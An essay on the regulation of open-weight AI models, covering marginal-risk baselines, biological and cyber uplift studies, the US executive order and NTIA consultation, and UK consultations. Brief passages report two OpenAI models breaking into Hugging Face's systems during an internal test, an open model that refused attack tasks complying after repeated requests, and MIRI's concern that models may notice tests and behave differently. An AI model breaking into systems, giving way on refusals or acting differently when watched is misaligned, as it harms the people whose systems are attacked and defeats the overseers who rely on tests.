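A single developer still has good reason to use the moving baseline. If an equally capable open model is already available, withholding another one protects almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, says a fixed baseline can handicap companies with less careful competitors, while a moving one allows "risk creep". A legislature, however, can bind every developer in its territory at once. It should therefore compare what happens if they all publish with what happens if none do, and include only the developers it cannot reach in the baseline.

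The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the question of when to act as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The dilemma is sharper for published weights than for most technology because nobody can recall them. But delaying a release is useful only if someone learns something or strengthens a defence in the meantime. This supports six months of testing but gives little support to waiting for proof that a model is safe, since no experiment can rule out every misuse.

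### Experiments on biological threats

In early 2024, the RAND Corporation and OpenAI published two of the first controlled studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. RAND had small teams role-play attackers and write plans, some using a language model and the internet and others only the internet. Experts then judged how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students, and let half of each group use GPT-4 alongside the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

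According to Kapoor and colleagues, both studies found no significant improvement in access to the information an attacker needs. The results supported the critics' view of the models available then. But both tested planning on paper, and neither compared a hosted model with published weights.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of the question. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks. Together the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a type of virus used in gene therapy as the stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff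 who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

P is the probability that the AI group would do at least this well relative to the other group if the models made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, the models did not help people complete the core tasks, the main outcome. They did seem to help with parts of the work, since the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

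The effect may have been modest because the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, although their instructions for growing cells were usable. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the equipment.

The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group completed them that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95 per cent range is more informative because it indicates that an average effect above 2.6 times is unlikely.

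Hong and colleagues ran the models without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the AI group was in roughly the position of novices who had downloaded an equally capable model and removed its safeguards. In the notation above, the trial comes close to measuring C − A for novices, and it suggests that publishing a model of mid-2025 quality would have given them modest help at most. The trial did not cover trained biologists, models fine-tuned for the purpose, or the much stronger models of late 2026. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

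Tests that involve no laboratory work have produced more alarming results. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory problems. Several companies put extra safeguards on new models in 2025. Even if the companies were too cautious, these safeguards matter to the dispute because filters and bans work only while the provider controls access. The risk added by publishing weights (C − B) therefore grows as hosted safeguards improve, even when the open and closed models are equally capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up over successive releases.

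### The gap in cyber capability

Security researchers can test hacking ability more directly by letting a model attack a simulated network. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates how many months the best open models trail the closed ones. For each open model, the institute looked for the closed model with similar results and compared their release dates.

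On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. The institute also used a longer exercise called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this exercise as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. These two comparisons give the estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

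Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open model, refused some tasks but complied after the request was repeated a few times. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5, although V4-Pro did not get as far. At V4-Pro's price, an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

UK AISI treats the network exercise as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The results also do not show whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot carry out a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, unlike well-protected real networks. The institute did little to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate also does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos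 Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

A newer open model soon reduced the gap in some respects. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned publication of its weights (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the flaws on average.

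A model can therefore trail the most capable models and still be dangerous. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed within months.

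The gap between closed and open models measures how long a capability is available only behind a provider's safeguards. The marginal risk of publishing weights also depends on how many attacks those safeguards prevent, which the gap does not measure. A law that stopped only American companies from publishing would not have lengthened the gap, because all three open models in these tests came from Chinese developers.

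The results also weaken the 2024 finding that open models add little risk in this field. That finding depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, by August 2026 US companies were limiting their most capable hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations. Those organisations have better tools than attackers who rely on open models. But nobody can predict who will be attacked next, and for most other companies and governments, open models may be the only realistic basis for AI-assisted defence. Keeping weights private does not guarantee safety either. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, two of the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

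*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a paper that supports developing better safeguards for open models, still calls it unclear how much risk these models add compared with closed ones.

### Common ground in Carnegie's 2024 report

People on both sides had already found they could agree on a good deal without an estimate of how much risk published weights add. In April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment gathered experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in Bellagio, Italy, and in July it published a statement with 18 authors. They included Elizabeth Seger, as well as Deborah Raji and Aviya Skowron, who had both signed Mozilla's letter.

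Bateman and colleagues agreed that open and closed models both have legitimate uses and will continue to coexist. They regarded openness as a matter of degree, and distinguished open models from open-source software, whose code people can analyse much more fully. They thought publishing weights tends to magnify a model's good and bad effects. As of mid-2024 they saw no compelling evidence that any major company had published a model it clearly should have withheld, though they called this judgement tentative.

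They also accepted that some models, mostly future ones, could justify tighter control. For these they recommended "precautionary friction", meaning staged release or structured access while developers learn more about the risks. They wanted release decisions to depend on marginal risks and marginal benefits, with more testing for more capable models. They added that these decisions partly reflect how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate, since the evidence will always be incomplete. They wanted decision-makers to be consistent and explain their reasons.

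Each side made a real concession. Supporters of openness accepted that some weights might have to stay private, and supporters of restriction accepted that most need not. But the statement committed nobody to any action and left 17 questions open, including who should decide and what role governments should play in testing. Its authors did not choose a baseline for marginal risk, and they disagreed about whether better tests would resolve the dispute. Some hoped tests would show how close a model was to a danger zone, while others expected people to go on arguing about where the danger zone begins.

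## The 2023 US executive order and the consultation on open weights

While Carnegie's experts were debating who should decide about open weights, the US government was holding a public consultation on the subject. President Joe Biden had called for it in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order required some developers to report to the government but did not stop anyone from publishing weights. In July 2024, the consultation led to advice not to restrict open weights "at this time". Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

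### What the order required

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It relies on powers that existing laws give the government, and a later president can revoke it. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, covers "dual-use foundation models". A model belongs to this class if it has five features:

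- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its training data and does not need people to label the data.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It works in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

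The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. This makes sense for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards, but the definition also covers hosted models.

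Companies developing these models, or intending to, had to tell the government about their training runs, the results of their safety tests, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them. Biden set temporary compute thresholds for this duty until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed a cluster would reach the model threshold in

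10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

though real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed.

Developers had to report models above the threshold, but they did not have to wait for approval. A company could have reported such a model and then published the weights, after which its reports on who held them would have been of little use. Llama 3.1 405B was below the threshold.

Biden's executive order left the question of restricting weights to later reports. It asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Section 4.6, which dealt with open weights directly, imposed no restrictions. It noted that publishing weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave the Commerce Department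 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with policy recommendations.

### The request for comment

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, ran the consultation. It published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and gave the public until 27 March to reply.

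NTIA asked nine main questions, most with several parts. It wanted to know what "widely available" should mean, for instance whether weights would qualify if 10,000 organisations held them, or a million, or only if they were openly published. It asked how the risks and benefits of open models compared with those of closed ones, how long open models took to catch up, and whether anyone could regain control of weights after publication. It also asked what lessons open-source software offered and whether sites such as Hugging Face should host models that fail safety standards. The remaining questions included what part the government should play in "supporting or restricting" access to weights, and whether 10^26 operations would remain a useful threshold.

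NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362 and summarises 31 of them, nearly all favourable to open models. The Open Source Initiative promotes open-source software and left out two of the groups that wanted restrictions, so its list is a poor guide to how opinion divided overall.

### The case for restriction

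One of those two groups was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. MIRI (2024) did not think the models of the time could cause one, and it regarded the value of open models to researchers as a reason to make those models more open. It wanted to set a precedent that developers of later models would publish weights only if they were confident that this would cause no significant harm.

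MIRI proposed that testers check a model for misuse risk by trying to get its help with dangerous tasks, using every feasible enhancement. If they failed, and had good reason to think they had brought out the model's full abilities, the developer might consider the model safe to publish. But MIRI argued that nobody could yet establish the limits of a model's abilities, partly because people keep discovering new ways to improve models after release. It added that a model might notice a test and behave differently, and that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had shown early signs of this. These points mean that the developer of a very capable model probably could not have met MIRI's standard in 2024, whatever the model was like.

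MIRI accepted the compute threshold for deciding which developers should share safety information, but expected it to go out of date. It estimated that the computing needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months. After two years, a developer could then match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using

10^26 × (1/2)^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25

operations, an eighth of the threshold. MIRI wanted a regulator with the power to lower the threshold quickly. It also suggested that the government fund limited access to the insides of powerful models, so that researchers could study them without receiving the weights.

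The other group was the Center for AI Policy, which was about to release its bill for a licensing agency. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to get better at predicting when highly capable AI might arrive, and to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

### The case against restriction and OpenAI's middle position

According to the Open Source Initiative, Meta (2024) argued that wide availability of American open models served the national interest, and asked for common risk assessment standards. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned NTIA about general claims that open models are dangerous, especially claims from AI companies that want protection from competition. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, wanted developers to be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level" and wanted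 rules to apply to the companies that put models into consumer products and high-risk uses.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, compared open weights with encryption, which the US government had once tried to control. It predicted that restrictions would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness without reducing risk. The comparison is a fair warning about how hard it is to stop files from crossing borders, but it is less helpful for judging whether the harm would be worth preventing, because encryption mostly protects its users. Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) also opposed regulation.

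Stanford HAI (2024), the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) and other academic and civil society groups asked NTIA to focus on marginal risk. CDT wanted the risk comparison to include smaller models that pose similar risks but whose spread would be much harder to control. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) proposed that federal agencies assess marginal risk themselves and consider it when buying AI.

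OpenAI (2024) took a position in between. It proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more assess them for catastrophic risk before any release, hosted or open, and reduce any high risk first. Developers of cheaper models would be exempt, since the tests could use up much of their budget. Before publishing weights, a developer should also test what a malicious user could make the model do by fine-tuning it. If a model proved too dangerous, the developer could limit it to hosted access while others prepared. For instance, power companies and other critical services could get early access to improve their defences.

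The best evidence for hosting in OpenAI's comment was that the company had worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. NTIA later pointed out that the hackers had also chosen closed models when open ones were available. Both readings are reasonable, since hosting let OpenAI catch the hackers but had not kept them out. The comment praises the government's voluntary approach and doesn't mention licensing, which Sam Altman had recommended to the Senate ten months earlier.

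### How NTIA used marginal risk

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024, adopted marginal risk as its test and assessed benefits the same way. A risk counts only if it is greater with open weights than with a closed model of the same class, and greater than the risk from smaller AI models or other technology, such as search engines. When the government is considering restricting weights, the risk must also exceed what already published models make possible.

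A new open model might give useful help with a cyberattack that hosted models refuse to assist and search engines do not explain. It would meet the first two conditions in NTIA's definition of marginal risk, but if an older open model gives the same help, the new one adds no marginal risk. Because the baseline moves as more open models are released, this test suits a decision about a single model but can hide a growing total risk. NTIA seems to have recognized this problem, since it added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

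The July 2024 report's findings on particular harms were mostly uncertain. In its assessment, no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help towards weapons of mass destruction than they could find on the internet, though future models might. It described the added risk of cyberattacks as unclear and suggested that phishing might be the most significant part of that risk in the near term. Rival states could use American weights for military work and so get around US limits on chip exports. But if American developers stopped publishing weights, other countries might build on a competitor's models.

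The harm with the best evidence was sexual imagery of children and of adults who had not consented, as earlier studies had also found. But NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the order's definition of dual-use foundation models, and no open image generator was larger than that. Restricting dual-use foundation models would therefore not have addressed this harm.

Parameter counts were a poor guide to ability as well. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the definition but beat Llama 2 70B, which met it, on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

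### The three policy options

NTIA compared three courses of action.

| Option | Possible measures | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict weights | Bans, export controls, licences, compulsory staged release or structured access | Keeps dangerous models from criminals and rival states | Slows safety research, makes models harder to inspect, may drive investment abroad, and achieves little if other countries publish |
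| Monitor and prepare | Testing, audits, research, and compulsory disclosure where appropriate | Gives the government time to learn and lets it aim at specific risks | Costs money, burdens small companies and may expose trade secrets |
| Accept or promote openness | No action, or subsidies and purchasing rules that favour open models | Burdens developers least and helps small firms and academics | Leaves the government less able to see a serious risk coming or respond to it |

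Under a structured access regime, the government would decide who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into a product. A narrow restriction, such as one covering only certain models trained on biological data, would have fewer drawbacks than a broad one. Some commenters argued that any such restriction might violate the First Amendment, because some courts have treated publishing software as protected speech.

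NTIA chose monitoring because it did not find enough evidence to conclude that restrictions were appropriate, or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would prevent researchers and regulators from gathering the evidence needed for a better decision. This argument has some merit, since outsiders learn a lot from studying weights. But if a published model turns out to be dangerous, it will be too late to withdraw it. NTIA acknowledged this problem, noting that evidence for a restriction "might arise only after" the models concerned had been released.

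### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA proposed monitoring closed models for early warning of what open models might later do. Open models tend to match closed ones within months or years, so a dangerous ability in a closed model suggests that people will later be able to download a model with the same ability. The government would encourage audits of the best closed models and require them where it had the authority. It would also set criteria for which models need testing before their developers publish the weights. For each specific risk on a list it maintained, it would track indicators, set thresholds for them, and identify possible responses.

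In the evaluation step, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also estimate the "policymaking runway", the time between when a new ability appears in closed models and when it appears in open ones. Restrictions work best within that period, because once an open model has the ability, removing it from circulation may be impossible.

Commenters disagreed about how long open models would take to match closed ones. MIRI put the lag at roughly two years, from the release of GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to that of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model of similar ability, in December 2023. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the think tank CNAS, thought rising costs and secrecy might lengthen it. But in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at only four to seven months. NTIA's consultation and report had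 taken five months, and they were only the first stage of deciding what to do. A government that began its inquiry when a closed model showed a dangerous ability could easily finish after an open model had the same ability.

The final step was to act if "the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". The government could then allow the public only hosted access to a class of models or, in an extreme case, no access. It could also order hosting sites to remove restricted weights. NTIA suggested that the authority might come from existing export control law or from Congress, but did not examine the question in detail. It also wanted officials to consider other remedies, such as controls on dangerous materials or better filters for phishing emails, which might reduce a risk more effectively than limits on weights.

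NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks. Much of its advice was therefore to hire experts and build that capacity.

### Whether the report set a trigger

An appendix to NTIA's report contains the closest thing to a trigger, a template for assessing the risk that AI could enable more people to make a weapon. Officials would determine how much training someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. The template lists possible responses for each combination.

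| Source of materials | Average person | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
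| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of a certain class, "materials" means restricting the ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on services that let customers fine-tune closed models. Restricting models is a possible response in 11 of the 16 cells, but it is the only response in just two. In both, people without advanced training could make the weapon, but the materials are heavily regulated, so there is presumably little more to do about them.

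This template is more specific than anything in the main text, but it does not set a measurable trigger. NTIA presented it as an illustration of how officials might decide and said it did not propose actual thresholds. Even as an illustration, it gives no test score or success rate for judging that an average person "can" make a weapon. In the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2 per cent of the novices with AI models completed the core tasks, and an official using the template could not have told whether that was enough. Evaluators would test both open and closed models and consider how much help a model adds, but the grid depends only on a person's training and the source of the materials. It does not separate the risk that published weights add from the risk that hosted models already create, although NTIA based the rest of its analysis on that comparison.

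NTIA did not set a numerical threshold because it expected any such measure to go out of date, though it thought operation counts could give a first indication of which models deserve scrutiny. It listed ten factors to consider, including training data, versatility and the number of people using a model, without saying how to combine them. This gave officials flexibility, but no test result would have obliged them to act, and developers could not know in advance which result would stop a release.

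### How the advice compared with what each side wanted

Opponents of restriction got most of what they had asked for. Developers remained free to publish model weights, and NTIA agreed that anyone proposing a restriction should first show evidence of marginal risk. It also recommended incentives for research and innovation with open models. But it rejected, at least as a permanent rule, Databricks's view that even frontier models should have open weights, and it was willing to accept compulsory audits and disclosure.

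Supporters of restriction gained a statement from the US government that limiting the release of weights might one day be right. NTIA also took up measures that MIRI and the Center for AI Policy had sought, such as better forecasting and access to closed models for independent researchers. But it decided against them on the burden of proof. MIRI wanted developers to show that a model was safe before publishing it, while NTIA wanted the government to show that the risks clearly outweighed the benefits before blocking publication. NTIA's choice was reasonable for the models of 2024, because their risks were low enough, but it was riskier for later models because it depended on the government building a monitoring system and acting quickly on the results.

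### After the revocation

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that the government had less than six months to build that system before Trump revoked the order. The revocation ended the order's requirement that developers tell the government about large training runs and who held their weights. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo anything that conflicted with the new policy. The revocation did not make it easier to publish weights, because Biden's order had never restricted their publication.

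NTIA's report was only advice, so nobody had to repeal it. There is no sign that the government completed the list of risks and thresholds that NTIA had recommended. Some of the testing continued. NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to examine leading models. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to test the open model Kimi K3 in 2026. That work compares open models with closed ones, much as NTIA had wanted, but no threshold ties the results to decisions about publication. In June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on voluntary early government access to frontier models that does not authorise compulsory licensing.

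## UK consultations on highly capable models

Britain also held consultations in this period. In March 2023 the government called rules for large models premature. Less than a year later it accepted that every country would eventually need binding rules. In July 2024, after a change of governing party, it promised a law, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Its most detailed advice on releasing models, from October 2023, came close to recommending structured access, but companies did not have to follow it.

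### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government set out its first plan in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would apply shared principles, such as fairness and transparency, to AI use in their own fields. The principles would have no legal force at first, though ministers expected to legally require regulators to take account of them later.

Large language models fitted this plan badly because the same model might be used in a search engine, a medical device and a legal service, so no single regulator was likely to be responsible for it. Open models made it even harder to decide who should be responsible for a harmful result, because a developer may not know who has adapted its weights. The government thought open models could spread the benefits of AI but said they "can cause harm without adequate guardrails". It still thought it was too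 early to regulate foundation models, because doing so might stifle innovation.

The consultation paper suggested a possible legal duty to report models above a certain size, measured by training compute. It noted that this measure would reveal less about who had access to powerful models if development became more open. For instance, a register of large training runs would have listed Meta as the developer of Llama 2, but not the people who downloaded it. The consultation asked whether compute was a useful measure and how regulators could assign legal responsibility for open models. It did not ask about restricting the publication of weights.

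### *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*

In autumn 2023 the UK government prepared to host an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It asked seven leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand, and all seven did. On 27 October it published a companion guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), to help readers judge those policies. The guide covers nine kinds of practice, including testing models, protecting weights and auditing training data. The government called it a "potential menu" and did not require companies to adopt any of the practices.

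The first practice, responsible capability scaling, covers how a company would decide on a model's release. The company chooses in advance how much risk it will accept, for example from cyberattacks. It turns that limit into thresholds, with tests specific enough for different observers to agree on the result, and commits to particular safeguards if a model crosses one. Because a model can improve faster than expected, the company should also set an earlier warning threshold. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company should be prepared to pause training or restrict access.

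Officials distinguished several stages of deployment, from small-scale internal use, to a public API, to "irreversible deployment", such as open-sourcing. They advised companies to release models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones, so that a company could notice harm while it could still act. They also acknowledged that the benefits of open models, including for safety research, may sometimes outweigh the added risk.

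The advice for hosted models was much more detailed. Companies were advised to filter both requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and practise withdrawing a model quickly. Identity checks could become stricter as the danger rose. A company might let only verified users at established businesses, nonprofits and universities fine-tune a model, use looser filters or access a model with high potential for misuse. Users who lost access should be able to appeal. Outside testers should get a version without safeguards and be able to fine-tune it, but normally through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

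This amounts to tiered access, with publication of the weights as a possible last step. Officials admitted that a developer that publishes weights cannot use many methods for preventing misuse, though it can still try to enforce its licence. The guide has no test for when a model is ready for publication, so a company could follow all its advice and still make that irreversible decision on its own judgement.

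### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

At the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a shared need to manage the risks of advanced AI. Participants discussed open models mainly in small groups. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries of the groups' conclusions. The UK government published these summaries as host and did not adopt them as its own policy.

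One group, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, noted that open models help research and transparency, but that nobody can withdraw one with dangerous capabilities after its release. It thought this "merits particular concern" and called for an open discussion of risks and benefits. Another group's agenda included licensing and open-source models, but its chair's summary contains no recommendation on either. A group of scientists advised discussing open and closed release "but not too heatedly". It also wanted developers to bear the burden of proving safety and to build in off switches that users could not remove, which would be very hard to do in a model with published weights.

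The government also announced the AI Safety Institute, a state body that would test advanced models before and after release. Leading companies promised it priority access. Its remit covered both open models and those with access controls. It was not a regulator and did not aim to certify any model as safe. If it found a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with existing authorities.

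That arrangement can work for a hosted model, because a cooperative company can restrict the model after a bad result. With an open model, the institute has to find the problem and persuade the developer to act before publication. Promises of early access therefore mattered more for open models, but they were voluntary, and developers that had not made them had no obligation to give the institute access.

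### What the Lords committee heard

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee spent the second half of 2023 investigating large language models. It heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. In its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, the committee noted that witnesses' commercial interests partly shaped their arguments about openness.

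Supporters of open models talked mostly about competition. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes image models, said that weak action in earlier digital markets had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, pointed out that open-source software had once allowed Google to compete with Microsoft. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, warned against using speculative risks to justify letting large AI companies form a government-protected cartel. OpenUK (2024), which represents open technology in Britain, added that openness would build trust and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. The UK also had an economic interest in the question, because only a small proportion of its roughly 3,170 AI companies were likely to build their own language models, while more would use them in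 their products.

Witnesses who were more wary of open models focused on control. Google and Microsoft generally supported open technology but thought powerful open language models were risky enough to need more guardrails. Google DeepMind told the committee that people can get round any safeguard on an openly available model, and that the spread of its capabilities cannot be reversed. The photo agency Getty Images opposed exempting open models from obligations that applied to everyone else. The committee also cited reports that users had turned the leaked LLaMA model into hate speech chatbots within two weeks.

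To show how cheaply models can spread, the report describes open models that take six hours and a few hundred dollars to train, citing a chatbot called Koala. But Koala is a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, so the figures leave out what Meta spent on the original. They show that published weights are cheap to adapt, which supports the worry about misuse, but they don't show that anyone can build a capable model from scratch.

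Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, came closest to explaining the government's own view. He told the committee that if open models could be frozen at their current abilities, "we would be very much in favour of it", but he was worried about the next generation. Seger and colleagues take much the same position in their paper, which the committee cited on the lack of an "undo" function.

### The committee's findings

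The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the spread of highly capable open models was a credible security risk, but that banning them entirely would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective". It reasoned that many of the models would be hosted abroad and that closed models could leak or be stolen. It asked the AI Safety Institute to look for ways to track models after release, and to review how far it was safe to publish the weights, code and training data of some types of model. It also wanted ministers to make competition an explicit goal of AI policy and to avoid rules that would stifle low-risk open developers.

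The committee thought a catastrophe (thousands of deaths in Britain and tens of billions in damage) was unlikely within three years but could not rule one out. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs. The committee called it naive to rely on voluntary agreements for long. The turmoil at OpenAI in late 2023 had shown that the company leaders who make a deal with a government can be replaced overnight, and Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese companies.

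The committee therefore recommended compulsory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, with results going to the government. Officials would be able to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a model's release, order a recall, and tell websites to take a model down if it posed a credible threat to public safety. Existing law gave them few such powers. The committee left the tests themselves to the institute, and one witness warned that it would be hard to agree on what counts as a pass.

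These powers differ greatly in value for open models. A takedown order could make a model harder for casual users to find, but neither it nor a recall would remove copies already on private computers. Suspending a release would keep the weights private if the tests took place before release and the developer was subject to British law. The power to suspend a release is weaker than a licensing requirement, because a developer could publish unless officials stopped it. It would still have limited the publication of weights, and it was more precise than anything the government had proposed.

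### The government's case for binding duties

Later that month ministers replied to the consultation in a paper with the same title as the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. They still preferred to regulate most AI by how it is used, but now thought this approach could miss serious risks from highly capable general-purpose systems.

The response illustrates the gap with a hypothetical case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's foundation model. The tool discriminates against an applicant because of the data used to train the model. Equality law tends to hold the accountancy firm responsible, although it is the party least able to fix the fault. Ministers concluded that duties on the model's developer might work better.

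They also doubted that voluntary measures would last, because companies were competing to release ever more capable systems, their commercial interests might not match the public good, and agreements would be harder to manage if more firms reached the frontier. The UK government expected that all countries would "in time" want compulsory rules for such systems. Its proposed rules would cover only the few developers of the most powerful systems, using thresholds that combined training compute with capability tests and that officials could update. Developers might have to manage risks, disclose information about training data, and act against misuse.

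But ministers would legislate only if they concluded that existing safeguards were inadequate, that companies could not be trusted to carry out voluntary measures properly, and that current legal powers could not fill the gap. They would also need to be confident that the new duties would reduce risk substantially without holding back innovation and competition too much. For published weights, waiting for voluntary measures to fail is risky, because the failure might be the publication of a dangerous model. NTIA's advice in the United States had the same problem.

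The response was careful and rather vague on open release. Ministers thought openness had been beneficial overall and would remain critical to science. They saw growing agreement on the need to explore testing the most powerful models before deployment, including models that developers planned to publish. They suggested that the results "could inform the deployment options available for a model". Test results might then lead to hosted access for one model and open release for another, but ministers did not propose this. They instead asked whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release, how to set the thresholds, what the controls might be and what harm the controls could do.

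The official list of questions now included the one missing from the white paper. The government planned to discuss that question with experts in the summer and publish an update on developers' duties by the end of 2024, but it lost the July general election before it could carry out these plans.

### The promised bill

Labour won that election with a manifesto promising binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, was more tentative. Ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation for these developers, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

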